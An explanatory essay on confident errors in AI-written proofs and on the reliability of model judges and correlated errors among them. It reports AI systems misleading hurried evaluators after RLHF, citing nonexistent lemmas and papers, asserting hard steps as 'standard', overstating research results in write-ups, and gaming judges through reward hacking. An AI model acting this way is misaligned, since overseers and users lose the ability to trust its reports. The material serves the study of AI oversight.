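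By 10 October, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others. If these concerned 17 different results, people had found problems in about 5% of the release within four days. Leech and colleagues consider repairs normal in mathematics at this level. The true share of results with mistakes is surely higher, because few people could have read much of the release by then. If the October papers are like the 11 OpenAI preprints that Nie and colleagues checked, mistakes may be common but fatal ones fairly rare.

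### Correction over time

Refereeing has never guaranteed that a proof is correct. Alfred Kempe published a proof of the four-colour theorem in 1879, and it stood for 11 years before Percy Heawood found the error. *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* (2026), a history of how mathematicians decide that a proof is correct, describes, by contrast, a proof that passed refereeing and appeared in a journal but that mathematicians did not accept. One could therefore argue that a referee's report is only an early step. On this view, mathematicians find the remaining errors when they teach a result, generalise it or try to use it, and they could do the same with results from AI.

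There is a lot of truth in this, and correction can now be quick. The first batch of First Proof, in February 2026, had no formal grading. OpenAI (2026) changed its mind about one of its attempts after reading the organisers' commentary and other people's analysis. The organisers already had a solution to that problem, but the October withdrawals happened within days and without a solution already in hand.

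A later result can also settle whether a theorem is true before anyone has finished checking its first proof. One of the October papers proved that the Riemann zeta function and the related Dirichlet *L*-functions have no zeros with real part above 7/8. Six weeks later, Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis and its generalisation to those functions, which puts all their nontrivial zeros at real part 1/2 and so immediately implies the earlier theorem. Dozens of people rebuilt the new proof on their own machines within a day, and it gained acceptance without journal refereeing.

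However, correction depends on people paying attention, and these problems were famous. An error in an obscure result could go unnoticed for decades. This used to do little harm, because few people notice errors in theorems that are rarely used, and those are usually where unnoticed errors are. When models write papers that build on one another, an unnoticed error is more likely to be in a result that other papers use. Four other papers in OpenAI's release cite the one on the zeta function, and the paper on Hilbert's tenth problem already rests on two unconfirmed results. An error in such a result could spread through several papers before a specialist had read the original.

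Referees may also respond to the extra work by passing it back to authors. *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* describes what happened after its author submitted a long paper to a number theory journal in 2026. The reviewer suggested that an author who truly believed the argument should write it out in Lean, with the help of AI coding agents, before submitting it anywhere. The author spent months doing so and found a gap in the proof. The advice was good, and giving it took the reviewer much less work than finding the gap would have.

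The reply works best for mathematics, where a wrong theorem can usually wait until someone finds the error. A physician has to choose a treatment long before a community of experts has examined the model's advice, and each patient's case may get only one review. Programmers are somewhere in between, because they can patch a defect after release, but a customer may have lost a refund by then.

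## Why wrong answers from strong models look right

Idrissi worried most about errors surrounded by sensible mathematics, and strong models produce a lot of it. An output is *confident but wrong* if it is incorrect and gives no warning about the part that fails. For example, a model might rely on a false lemma and then state that the theorem is proved. If the model had added that it could not verify the lemma, the proof would still fail, but the reader would know where to look. When an output comes with a probability, someone has to choose a cut-off, such as 90%, above which a wrong answer counts as confident.

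### Three meanings of confidence

*Stated confidence* is the certainty expressed in the output. It can be a number or a phrase such as "this completes the proof". A flat assertion also counts as high stated confidence, because most readers will take it as certain.

*Fluent presentation* covers notation, structure, citations and prose. It can be excellent even when the model states low confidence, as when it gives a well-organised argument but says at the start that the argument is incomplete.

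A model's *internal estimate* is the probability it assigns to its own answer being right. Researchers can measure this, for instance, by asking the model whether its answer is true and recording the probability it gives to "yes". *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites work by Kadavath and colleagues in which larger models were reasonably good at estimating this probability on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions.

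A model may state an answer flatly even when its internal estimate of being correct is low. Better training or scoring could fix this by getting the model to report its uncertainty. If the estimate is high and the answer is wrong, the model has no internal sign of the error to report.

The mechanisms below would produce confident errors even in a system that had no aim of misleading anyone. *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* (Howlett, 2026) quotes the mathematician Daniel Litt, who complains that "the models are not very honest" and contrasts them with students, who aren't trying to make errors. His complaint may be a fair description of how the outputs read.

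### Scoring that rewards guessing

Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that this scoring teaches models to guess, as it does students in a hard exam. If a model knows the answers to 60 of 100 questions and has a 25% chance of guessing each of the others correctly, guessing instead of saying "I don't know" raises its expected score from 60 to 70.

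| | Right | Wrong | Blank | Score with no penalty | Score with −1 for each wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers everything | 70 | 30 | 0 | 70 | 40 |
| Leaves the doubtful ones blank | 60 | 0 | 40 | 60 | 60 |

When wrong answers carry no penalty, guessing raises the expected score by 10 points and adds 30 wrong answers. A developer who picks the higher-scoring version of a model will pick the one that guesses.

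If a wrong answer loses *c* points, a guess with probability *p* of being right has an expected score of *p* − (1 − *p*)*c*. This is positive only when *p* is above *c*/(1 + *c*). With First Proof's penalty of 1, the threshold is 50%, and a penalty of 9 would raise it to 90%.

Kalai and colleagues trace the original errors further back, to the stage when a model learns to predict text. If a model can't distinguish true statements of some kind from false ones, it will sometimes produce false ones. For example, a model citing a lemma in an old paper has learned from thousands of citations that a lemma number belongs in this position, but that paper may have appeared in its training data once or never. It then assigns "Lemma 4.2" and "Lemma 4.7" about the same probability, and whichever it writes will look like a real citation.

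Xu and colleagues proved in 2024 that no language model can avoid hallucination on every possible input. According to the summary in *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)*, the proof counts any mismatch between the model and the true answer as a hallucination. An "I don't know" would seem to be a mismatch too, so the result shows that a model can't always be right, but not that it has to be confidently wrong.

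Kalai and colleagues want the well-known benchmarks to change their scoring, because adding separate tests for hallucination would leave the main leaderboards rewarding guesses. But answering "I don't know" can mean losing a useful guess. A guess at a counterexample or a cipher key is useful even when it is probably wrong, because anyone can check it in minutes. Guessing does the most harm where checking is slow, so a single penalty for all tasks would be a crude remedy.

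### Training on human approval

After learning to predict text, a model usually goes through *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), which has three steps:

1. People rate or compare the model's outputs.
2. A second model, called a reward model, learns to predict their ratings.
3. The developer trains the first model to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly.

If raters can't tell a correct answer from a convincing wrong one, both earn the same reward. If they prefer a convincing wrong answer to an honest "I'm not sure", training will favour the wrong answer.

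In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen and colleagues (2024) tested how well people catch a model's wrong answers before and after RLHF. Evaluators had only a few minutes to judge each answer to a question about a long passage or a programming problem, and the researchers compared their verdicts with the true answers. After RLHF, evaluators approved the model's answers more often, but the model was no better at the tasks. The rate at which they accepted wrong answers as correct rose by 24.1% on the reading questions and 18.3% on the programming problems.

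The researchers then replaced the learned reward with an exact one, which rewarded an answer only if it was correct and a program only if it passed every test. Correctness improved, but human approval rose only slightly or fell. On the reading questions, the model had no incentive to explain itself well, so its explanations were often unconvincing and evaluators chose "unsure". Convincing people and being right are therefore separate skills, and a model tends to learn the one its developer rewards.

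The evaluators in this study were in a hurry, and the models are now old. An exact reward is also easier to provide in mathematics than in most fields. Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026) point out in *First Proof* that problems whose answer is a number or a formula suit both automatic grading and reinforcement learning. But a reward for the final answer does not directly depend on whether the argument leading to it is sound. A model trained that way could become very good at reaching right answers while its proofs still contained false steps.

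### Errors that survive filtering

Developers and users try to remove wrong outputs before anyone relies on them, and they remove the obvious ones first. Suppose a model produces 900 wrong proofs, 600 with obvious errors and 300 with subtle ones. An automatic filter catches 95% of the first group and 30% of the second, which leaves 30 proofs with obvious errors and 210 with subtle ones. A human reader then accepts 10% of the remaining proofs with obvious errors and 60% of those with subtle ones, so 3 proofs with obvious errors and 126 with subtle ones get through.

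| | Obvious errors | Subtle errors | Wrong proofs the reader passes | Reader's false-pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the filter | 600 | 300 | 240 | 27% |
| With the filter | 30 | 210 | 129 | 54% |

The filter is worth having because it nearly halves the number of wrong proofs that get through. But it also doubles the reader's false-pass rate, even though the reader is as careful as before. Training has a similar effect when developers penalise the errors their checks detect.

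In February 2026, eleven mathematicians published the first batch of First Proof, ten lemmas from their unreleased work whose proofs each ran to about five pages or less. They gave everyone a week to try them. According to the Harvard Mathematics Department, some of the solutions were nearly impossible to vet.

*Aletheia tackles FirstProof autonomously* (Feng, Jung and colleagues, 2026) describes Google DeepMind's attempt at FirstProof with a system called Aletheia. One part of the system generates a proof and another part criticises it. Gemini 3 Deep Think then reviewed each surviving proof as a journal referee might, marking it correct, wrong or fixable. The team ran two versions of Aletheia, A and B, on different base models. The final review rejected version B's proof for problem 3. It marked version A's proof for problem 7 as fixable and revised it, but human experts found the revised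 proof critically flawed.

The flaw resembles the one on page six of the topologist's proof. The *Euler characteristic* is a number that describes the shape of a space. If one finite space covers another exactly twice, its Euler characteristic is twice the other's. The proof applied this rule to an infinite space, where it can fail, so the contradiction it derived didn't follow.

Other checkers later accepted the same proof. Sun (2026), in *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification*, collected 21 proofs from the first batch, ten of them flawed, and gave them to judges based on GPT-5.4. All three of the simpler judging methods repeatedly accepted the flawed proof for problem 7. When asked to judge whole proofs, GPT-5.4 caught between seven and eight of the ten flawed ones on average. Sun describes the proofs it repeatedly missed as false mathematics that was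 unfamiliar to the model and presented in a rigorous-looking format. Ten flawed proofs are too few to estimate a reliable rate, but the result is what one would expect of errors that have already survived a filter.

### Errors at the hardest step

Abouzaid and colleagues report that referees of First Proof's second batch found that the models' solutions often handled routine parts meticulously while glossing over the hardest steps. The models sometimes asserted that a key claim followed from "standard arguments" or cited papers that did not contain the result. Nature reports that they hallucinated even when told explicitly to check their references.

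This pattern may arise because routine steps appear in thousands of papers, which gives a model many examples to learn from, while the hard step is usually the part that nobody has published. Mathematicians often write "it is well known that" when they skip an argument, so the phrase is a natural way for a model to continue when it has no argument to give. A reader who judges the hard step by the quality of the routine ones will trust it too much.

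The organisers saw several versions of this in February, when they tried their ten problems on Gemini 3.0 Deep Think and ChatGPT 5.2 Pro. According to Scientific American's *AI just got its toughest math test yet. The results are mixed*, the models produced confident proofs for all ten, but only two were correct. For problem 1, ChatGPT relied on a note on the problem author's homepage, which it said contained a detailed proof but which had only a very short sketch. For problem 4, it wrote three pages of standard facts, then asserted without details that a certain kind of calculation would finish the proof. Some attempts at problem 5 cited nonexistent lemmas, and one cited a nonexistent paper.

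Other attempts solved an easier problem. Problem 2 asked for one function that works in infinitely many cases, and some attempts constructed a different function for each case, which mathematicians already knew how to do. Only some of these attempts included an acknowledgment that the result was weaker.

Errors can also occur in steps that look too simple to check. Howlett writes that models sometimes make a crucial mistake deep in a tedious calculation. On problem 8, which concerns surfaces made of flat pieces, one proof relied on choosing neighbourhoods for the edges and corners so that no two overlapped. This is impossible, because every edge ends at a corner. Mohammed Abouzaid, who set the problem, knew the proof had to have a gap, but found it only after reading carefully. Abouzaid told Howlett that such mistakes are hard to anticipate because nobody who understood the terms would make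 them.

### How one proof failed

OpenAI's attempt at problem 2 shows several of these mechanisms. The problem is to determine whether a single function *W* can be paired with every member of an infinite family of mathematical objects called representations. Each representation must have a companion function *V* that makes a certain integral non-zero. OpenAI's *First Proof?* (2026) gives the correct answer, which is yes.

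The proof starts well. It uses a suitable *W* to reduce the problem to showing that a simpler integral, involving only *V*, is not zero. This is the difficult part, because positive and negative contributions to an integral can cancel out. The proof avoids cancellation by using a *V* that equals 1 on a small set of matrices and 0 on all the others that matter. The integral then equals the size of that set, which is positive.

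No such *V* exists. For every function that the problem allows as *V*, multiplying a matrix by a number multiplies the function's value by some non-zero constant. So if *V* is 1 at a matrix *k*, it must be 1 or −1 at −*k*. But −*k* usually lies outside the small set, and *V* is supposed to be 0 there.

Proposition 2.3 of the attempt states that such a *V* exists. Instead of a proof, there is a paragraph of references, which calls it "the familiar construction of the normalised Howe vector" and cites a section of a 2005 paper. The easier parts are much more careful. An earlier lemma checks one by one that a function is well defined, smooth and symmetric in the right way. In the simplest case, where the matrices are single numbers, the attempt fully explains a textbook fact. Everything after Proposition 2.3 follows correctly from it, so a reader who trusted the citation would find nothing else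 wrong.

OpenAI had tried to filter out errors. People chose some of the solutions from several attempts, and OpenAI asked the model to expand some proofs after experts commented. It also had the model exchange messages with ChatGPT to check and polish the work. The Sociable reported that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, listed problem 2 among six solutions that had "a high chance of being correct", based on expert feedback.

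The organisers published their solutions and comments the same night. Paul Nelson, who set problem 2, had examined a proof from a trial run by ChatGPT 5.2 Pro that used the same reduction as OpenAI's and then relied on a "standard Howe-vector existence result". Nelson explained that the claimed property never holds, because it contradicts the symmetry. He was commenting on the trial proof, but the same objection defeats OpenAI's proposition. Mathematicians discussing the submissions online soon pointed to possible holes in at least one of the six favoured solutions. Six days after posting its attempts, OpenAI said it now believed its solution to problem 2 was incorrect, crediting the official commentary and further analysis by the community.

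Two OpenAI models had therefore made nearly the same false claim, and both had presented it as standard. This is direct evidence of correlated errors, though only from one problem. It also suggests that the exchange with ChatGPT gave little protection against this error, since a ChatGPT model had already made it. The error was avoidable, though, since both versions of Aletheia solved problem 2, and every expert Google consulted agreed that the proofs were correct.

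A test that scored only the final answer would have given OpenAI's attempt full marks.

### Overstated research

In open-ended research, a result may be wrong without containing a false line that a referee could find. The experiments may have run properly but not support everything claimed in the write-up.

In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), the research group Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, but both models' write-ups overstated the results. Epoch could compare the results with the human method, but someone without a method to compare against would depend much more on the write-up. Two newer models did better but did not fully solve the task. They already knew of the human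 method, so their improvement is weak evidence that they are better at research.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents two research questions that researchers had studied in unpublished work. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the researchers who had studied the questions rejected both results. Two cases are too few to establish a failure rate, but they show that an agent can run every experiment successfully and still produce a result that people who know the question well reject. Few readers of an ordinary AI-written paper will have already worked on the same question.

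### Calibration and abstention

Good calibration, where stated confidence matches how often the model is right, doesn't eliminate confident errors. Suppose a model states 98% confidence in each of 1,000 answers and gets 980 right. It is perfectly calibrated, but its stated confidence doesn't distinguish the 20 wrong answers from the rest. Now suppose another perfectly calibrated model states 99.9% confidence in 900 answers and 81% in the other 100. It also makes about 20 mistakes, but about 19 of them are among the 100 doubtful answers. As models improve, users need confidence that varies with the chance of error, and a good calibration score doesn't guarantee that.

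The favourable results that *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* cites come from short questions with fixed answers. A long argument is harder to assess. If each of a proof's 50 steps has an independent 99% chance of being right, the whole proof has only a 61% chance. A model could judge every step well and still be far too confident in the conclusion.

There is better evidence that some systems can now decline to answer. Both versions of Aletheia returned no solution to the same four of the ten problems in the first batch. Feng and colleagues designed the system to do this because they think many researchers would accept fewer solutions if those solutions were more reliable. However, some of the blanks occurred because the system ran out of time, and these are weaker evidence of an ability to abstain.

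The two versions submitted 12 solutions in total, and most of the experts consulted judged nine of them correct. One of the nine, for problem 8, was accepted by only five of seven experts. The experts largely agreed about the mathematics but disagreed about whether a vague passage needed more than minor revisions. OpenAI submitted attempts at all ten problems and a week later considered at least five likely to be correct, with several still under review. A solution from Aletheia was therefore probably more trustworthy than one from OpenAI's model. But OpenAI's model solved two of the four problems that Aletheia left blank, so a system that abstains more is not necessarily more useful.

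Publicly available models could sometimes abstain too. On problem 6, which is to determine whether a certain constant exists, ChatGPT 5.2 Pro replied that it could not answer and instead gave a correct upper limit on the constant. Gemini claimed to have proved the same problem, but its explanation of the final part was so vague that the problem's author doubted anyone could complete it.

Feng and colleagues report that Aletheia was more accurate in February than the version they used on other problems in December 2025, after they improved both the base models and the system around them. In October, Anthropic's Siege left half of First Proof's problems blank, though the new penalty for wrong proofs may explain this as much as any change in the models.

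Abstaining removes only the errors that a system's own checks flag. Aletheia used about ten times as much computation on Problem 7 as on any earlier problem, partly because its proofs needed more rounds to pass its own critic. Only version B's proof was correct, but version A's had also passed the system's checks before it reached a human expert.

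## Language models as judges

Specialists can't read everything that models produce, so researchers and developers often have another model grade it. They give the judge model a prompt containing the task, the output and grading instructions, and it replies with a verdict or a score. This costs far less than an expert's time. The verdict's reliability depends partly on what the judge has to compare the output with.

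### With a key, with a rubric, or with neither

Suppose a chemistry test asks for the boiling point of ethanol, the key gives 78.4 °C, and a model answers "about 351.5 K". A program that compares text would mark this wrong. A judge model only has to recognise that the two temperatures are the same, which takes very little knowledge of chemistry. But grading this way assumes that the key is right and the question has only one answer.

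When a task has many acceptable answers, experts can often still list what a good one should contain. Suppose a patient who takes the blood thinner warfarin asks about using ibuprofen for a headache. A doctor's rubric gives three points for warning about bleeding, two for suggesting paracetamol instead, and one for telling the patient to ask a pharmacist. If the answer warns only that ibuprofen "can be hard on the stomach", the judge has to decide whether that counts as a warning about bleeding. Rubric grading works only if the judge can make such decisions and the rubric covers everything important. This rubric leaves out dosage, so an answer could earn all six points while recommending a dangerous dose of paracetamol.

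A judge without an answer key or a rubric has to rely on its own knowledge. To grade the topologist's ten-page proof correctly, it has to detect that the proof never shows the spaces are compact. A model that would have made the same mistake probably can't detect it.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) used one model's answers to multiple-choice questions to mark other models' answers. Each judge overrated models less accurate than itself, because some of their wrong answers matched its own. It underrated more accurate models, because it marked them wrong whenever they were right and it was not. Real judges usually see an argument as well as an answer, and a good argument might correct their mistakes, so the effect is probably weaker for them. Still, the result suggests that a judge will have the most trouble with models that are better than it is.

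### How judges compare with experts

*QEDBENCH* (Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues, 2026) tested rubric grading on 272 proof problems from advanced undergraduate and early graduate courses. Five models wrote solutions, and 48 people with doctoral-level training spent more than 1,000 hours grading them on a scale from 0 to 1. Seven judge models then graded the same solutions. A solution passed if it scored at least 0.9, a threshold that allowed gaps in the explanation but not errors in the reasoning.

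| Grader | Solutions passed | False-pass rate | False-rejection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 67.7% | – | – |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 74.1% | 38.0% | about 9% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 72.2% | 39.6% | 12.3% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 90.2% | 74.8% | about 2% |

The two approximate figures are calculated from the other columns. DeepSeek-V3's pass rate was the closest to the experts', but only because its mistakes partly cancelled out. About 13% of all solutions were incorrect but passed, and 8% were correct but rejected. GPT-5.2 Pro made fewer mistakes of both kinds, although its pass rate was further from the experts'.

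The judges' bias also varied by subject. In combinatorics, Llama 4 Maverick's scores averaged 0.36 higher than the experts'. In complex analysis, some judges were harsher than the experts, who accepted solutions that skipped standard steps.

One algebra proof had to show that a certain map leaves every fraction unchanged, but it assumed this instead. The expert gave it 0.5. All seven judges missed the circularity, and several gave the proof full marks.

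Some of the false passes are less serious than this, because a proof with one small calculation error also counted as wrong. GPT-5.2 Pro wrote the first drafts of the rubrics, which may have helped it, though experts then revised them. These judges are fairly old now, and newer ones may well do better.

*RealMath-Eval* (Mao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested another possible reason that judges and experts disagree, which is that grading is subjective. It used 224 answers that students had written in high-school mathematics exams. A second human grader re-marked 50 of them, gave the same mark as the first on 82%, and never differed by two points or more. The best of four judge models, given the same marking scheme and a reference solution, gave the right mark on only 38%. Depending on the model, the judges were off by at least two points on 26% to 49% of the answers.

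However, these were students' answers, and the judges did better on solutions that models had written to the same problems. Gemini 3 Pro's exact agreement rose from 38% to 68%, and its rate of two-point errors fell from 29% to 13%. The results on model-written solutions are more relevant to grading models. Some disagreements, including 26 of Gemini's 64 large errors on the students' answers, were about how much to penalise a mistake. These are weak evidence of whether the judge had noticed the mistake.

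### What expert guidance adds

If judges disagree with experts about how to grade, experts could explain their standards in more detail. Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues (2026) did this in *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* for the sources that models cite when answering questions about the news. They interviewed specialists and turned their reasoning into written standards, which sort sources into six types and flag state-controlled outlets. Two experts who had not helped write the standards then applied them to about 150 new sources. They agreed well on the type of source (Krippendorff's α was 0.83) and moderately on state control (0.69).

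A judge model built on these standards agreed closely with the experts about which sources were bad, with a Cohen's κ of 0.79 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). Two coding agents that wrote grading rules without expert help reached only 0.03 and 0.30.

This comparison put the coding agents at some disadvantage because they had never seen the experts' definition of a bad source. Some of the gap therefore reflects only whether a judge knew that definition. Most of the researchers work for Forum AI, which builds such judges. So far they have tested judges on source quality and political neutrality, but not on whether the claims in an answer are true.

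Gonzalez and colleagues found much less benefit from changing the rubric. GPT-5.2 Pro's scores correlated with the experts' at 0.69 under a general rubric and 0.67 under a stricter one that penalised using advanced theorems without proof. The experts had graded with the general rubric, so this shows only that the stricter instructions barely affected the judge, and another rubric might still help. But the circular proof suggests a limit to what rubrics can do. Expert guidance can tell a judge which sources experts distrust, but the judges that missed the circularity presumably didn't need to be told that circular arguments are invalid.

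### Judging research mathematics

Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, try to make such errors easier to notice. Their method has three steps:

1. A model rewrites the proof as a series of short modules, each with its own premises, conclusion and argument.
2. It checks each module separately, assuming that the modules it depends on are correct.
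3. A final pass decides which of the objections matter.

In one solution to an Olympiad problem, a model had shown that a certain set can't contain both *d* and −*d*. It later argued as if this meant that all the non-zero numbers in the set had the same sign. That doesn't follow, because the set {1, −2} meets the first condition but not the second. A reader could easily miss this change in a long proof, but the rewritten version put the earlier result next to the argument that misused it, and the judge found the error.

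The researchers built a test of this method from First Proof's second batch. They excluded one of the four AI systems and kept only solutions the referees agreed on, which left 13 flawed proofs and three correct ones. GPT-5.5 merged the referees' reports into a list of 24 distinct errors. To get credit for finding an error, a judge had to explain what was wrong, and GPT-5.5 decided whether its explanation matched the referees'.

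GPT-5.5 also served as the judge. It found 54% of the 24 errors (about 13) when it read each proof whole and 66% (about 16) when it checked the modules. Either way, about a quarter of its objections matched nothing on the referees' list. It found barely any more errors when it read the whole proofs several times, just as extra votes on whole solutions had helped little in the OSVerify experiments.

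A difference of three errors is small, and three correct proofs are too few to estimate a false-rejection rate. The researchers also tried a smaller model, GPT-5.4 mini, on 100 mathematics preprints whose authors had later corrected an error. After eight attempts, it still missed about 40% of the known errors with either method.

In *TCSAlgBench*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report better results from judging without a reference solution. They asked models to prove 398 theorems from recent papers in theoretical computer science. The citations in each proof were first checked against the original sources. GPT-5.5 then judged the proof three times, and the proof needed at least two passes to be accepted. One of the researchers checked ten of the accepted proofs and found them all correct.

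Ten proofs are too few to show that accepted proofs are nearly always right. If 26% of accepted proofs were wrong, a random ten would still all be correct about 5% of the time. The result is more encouraging about the false-pass rate, because the judge accepted so few proofs. The model that wrote these ten had at most about 15% of its attempts accepted in a single run. Even if 26% of those were wrong, they would make up only 4% of its attempts, and the false-pass rate would also be about 4%, provided that most of the rejected attempts really were wrong.

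That is far below the 38% that Gonzalez and colleagues measured for GPT-5.2 Pro. The judge was newer, but the theorems were also much harder, and many of the failed attempts may have been obviously incomplete. But GPT-5.5 wrote the ten proofs as well as judging them, which should have made it more likely to overlook its own mistakes.

Yang and colleagues also had Claude Opus 4.8 judge the same proofs. For the most successful of four ways of organising the work, GPT-5.5 had accepted proofs of 101 theorems and Opus proofs of 103. For another, GPT-5.5 had accepted 96 and Opus 84, which moved it from second place to third. So the choice of judge can change a ranking even when the overall results are similar.

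### Why a second model's agreement proves less than it seems

A second judge can catch errors that the first one missed, but how many it catches depends on how much their errors overlap. Suppose 100 of 1,000 outputs are wrong, and each of two judges passes every correct output and 30% of the wrong ones. After the first judge, 30 of the 930 outputs that passed are wrong, or 3.2%. If the judges' errors are independent, the second judge will pass only 9 of those 30, and 1.0% of the outputs that passed both checks will be wrong. If both judges miss the same errors, all 30 will remain.

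Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the formula for cases in between. If the judges' false-pass rates are *p*₁ and *p*₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, the share of wrong outputs that both pass is

*p*₁*p*₂ + ρ√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

With both rates at 30% and ρ at 0.4, this is 17.4%, so about 17 wrong outputs remain. The second judge removes 13 errors instead of the 21 it would remove if the two judges' errors were independent.

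A correlation of 0.4 is realistic. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured an average correlation of 0.39 between pairs of judges from seven model families. At this level, the fourth premise is too strong, since the second judge still removes over 40% of the errors that got past the first. But 0.39 is an average, and judges could miss the same errors much more often on some kinds of error.

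Models' errors also appear to become more alike as the models improve. Kim and colleagues looked at 71 models answering questions with four options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if each had picked a wrong answer at random. The rate was higher for more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a measure that adjusts for how often two accurate models would agree anyway. When nine judges marked 39 models without reference answers, they gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after the researchers accounted for accuracy. One judge from Alibaba's Qwen family rated a small Qwen model 71% accurate and a Llama model 67%, although the Llama model had scored ten points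 higher on a multiple-choice version of the test.

When an answer key is wrong, accurate models will all be marked wrong for the same correct answer. This may explain part of the trend, but probably not all of it, and it wouldn't explain why judges favour similar models.

*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) tested 67 models from 21 providers on competition mathematics. All 67 failed on 17 of 330 problems (5.2%), more than twice as many as the correlations between pairs of models predicted, though some of these could be errors in the answer key. When the science questions in GPQA Diamond had four options, there were hardly any that every model got wrong. Without the options, every model tested failed on the same 12.7%. Among many models, a few will usually pick the right option by luck, but they are much less likely to guess a free-form answer. Expert work rarely comes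 with options, so multiple-choice tests probably understate how often all the available models are wrong together.

Using judge models from different companies may not reduce shared errors much. Gorbett and colleagues tested pairs of open-weight models on true and false claims, reading each model's verdict from its internal activity. With one reading method, pairs from different families had a lower error correlation than pairs from the same family (0.26 against 0.36), but they accepted the same false claim almost as often (8.9% of the time against 9.8%). With another method, different-family pairs accepted the same false claim slightly more often than same-family pairs. How often two judges are both wrong also depends on their accuracy, and a less similar judge can be less accurate.

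### What voting can't remove

A judge's score can be wrong because of a bias that all the judges share or because of random error, and averaging several judges reduces only the random error. Suppose a report deserves 60 out of 100. Every judge gives it 10 points too many because it is well written, and each is also off by about 6 points at random. A single judge will give it about 70, plus or minus 6. The average of nine judges will be about 70, plus or minus 2, because the random errors partly cancel out while the extra 10 points remain. Someone who saw only the scores would be more confident in the panel's 70 than in a single judge's, although both are about 10 points too high.

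Shared errors are rarely identical, so averaging removes only a few of them. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) gives an example of twelve evaluators whose biases have a correlation of 0.9. Averaging all twelve reduces the bias about as much as averaging 1.1 independent evaluators would, while the random error falls to 29% of a single evaluator's.

For *k* judges whose errors have an average correlation of ρ, the number of *effective votes* is *k*/(1 + (*k* − 1)ρ). Kohli's nine judges, which decided whether one sentence follows from another, had about 2.2 effective votes. At that correlation, adding judges could not raise the number above 2.6. The majority verdict was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, whereas nine independent judges of the same accuracy would almost never be unanimously wrong.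 A verdict counted as right if it matched the majority of 100 people, and Kohli deliberately included sentences on which people disagreed, so some of the shared errors may have been reasonable readings.

A panel of models voting together can be less accurate than its best member. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. When models were wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. But identifying the best model requires an answer key. Without one, a panel at least protects against picking a bad judge.

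A panel of judges can also be more accurate than any of its members. *SynthAVE* (2026), which used judges to check product data for online shops, found this with 21 combinations of model and prompt, even though they amounted to only about 2.6 effective votes. Adding a new family of models helped more than adding a new prompt. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) reports that agreement among independently trained models can identify correct answers better than models trained specifically to score reasoning. According to the paper, the decisive condition is that the models make different errors.

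Asking one model the same question repeatedly is the easiest way to hold a vote, but it gives the least independent evidence. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed sets of 50 answers that GPT-4.1, an older model, gave to GPQA Diamond questions. In 77% of the sets, at least 80% of the answers were the same, but the majority answer was wrong in 48% of those sets. Higher agreement was only weakly associated with higher accuracy.

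Different kinds of judges may also make the same errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of a more specialised grading model. The results do not establish whether the cause was similar training, an overly literal reading of the rubric, or conventions that the human raters never wrote down.

Judges' scores can't reveal an error that all the judges share, because it produces no disagreement. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) makes this argument formally and concludes that finding such errors requires outside evidence, such as expert labels, or further assumptions about the judges. Training a model against a judge can also raise the model's scores without making its outputs more correct.

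Consistency checks can expose some errors that models share. If two models both accept that 61 is smaller than 72 and that 61 is larger than 72, they must share an error. In Gorbett and colleagues' tests, up to 37% of the claims that two models both accepted were false, and contradictions alone could prove that at least 11% were false.

### When a judge is good enough

How good a judge has to be depends on how its verdicts are used. GPT-5.2 Pro rejected 62% of wrong proofs, which is useful if an expert will read whatever passes but not nearly enough if nobody will. When measuring a strong model's accuracy, the judge's false-rejection rate matters most, and the evaluator has to know it precisely.

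*Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) warns against treating consistency statistics as evidence that an LLM judge is accurate. It recommends comparing the judge's verdicts with trusted labels, recording the direction of its errors, and rewording its instructions to see whether the verdicts change. The labels should come from experts who haven't seen the judge's verdicts, and they should cover outputs from the model that the judge will grade. Having a second expert label some of the same outputs, as Mao and colleagues did, shows how much agreement is realistic.

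A useless judge can still score well on a single summary number. Goldfarb and colleagues set a target of 0.70 for *F1*, which combines the share of a judge's positive verdicts that are right with the share of true positives it finds. If 90% of outputs are correct and a judge passes everything, its F1 is 0.95 for correct outputs and 0 for wrong ones. Weighted by how common each kind of output is, the average is 0.85. Goldfarb and colleagues also report an unweighted average, which would be only 0.47 here and would reveal the problem. Reporting the false-pass and false-rejection rates separately is simpler.

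Finding natural errors to test a judge on takes more work as models improve. If a model is right 98% of the time, experts would have to check about 1,500 outputs to find 30 wrong ones.

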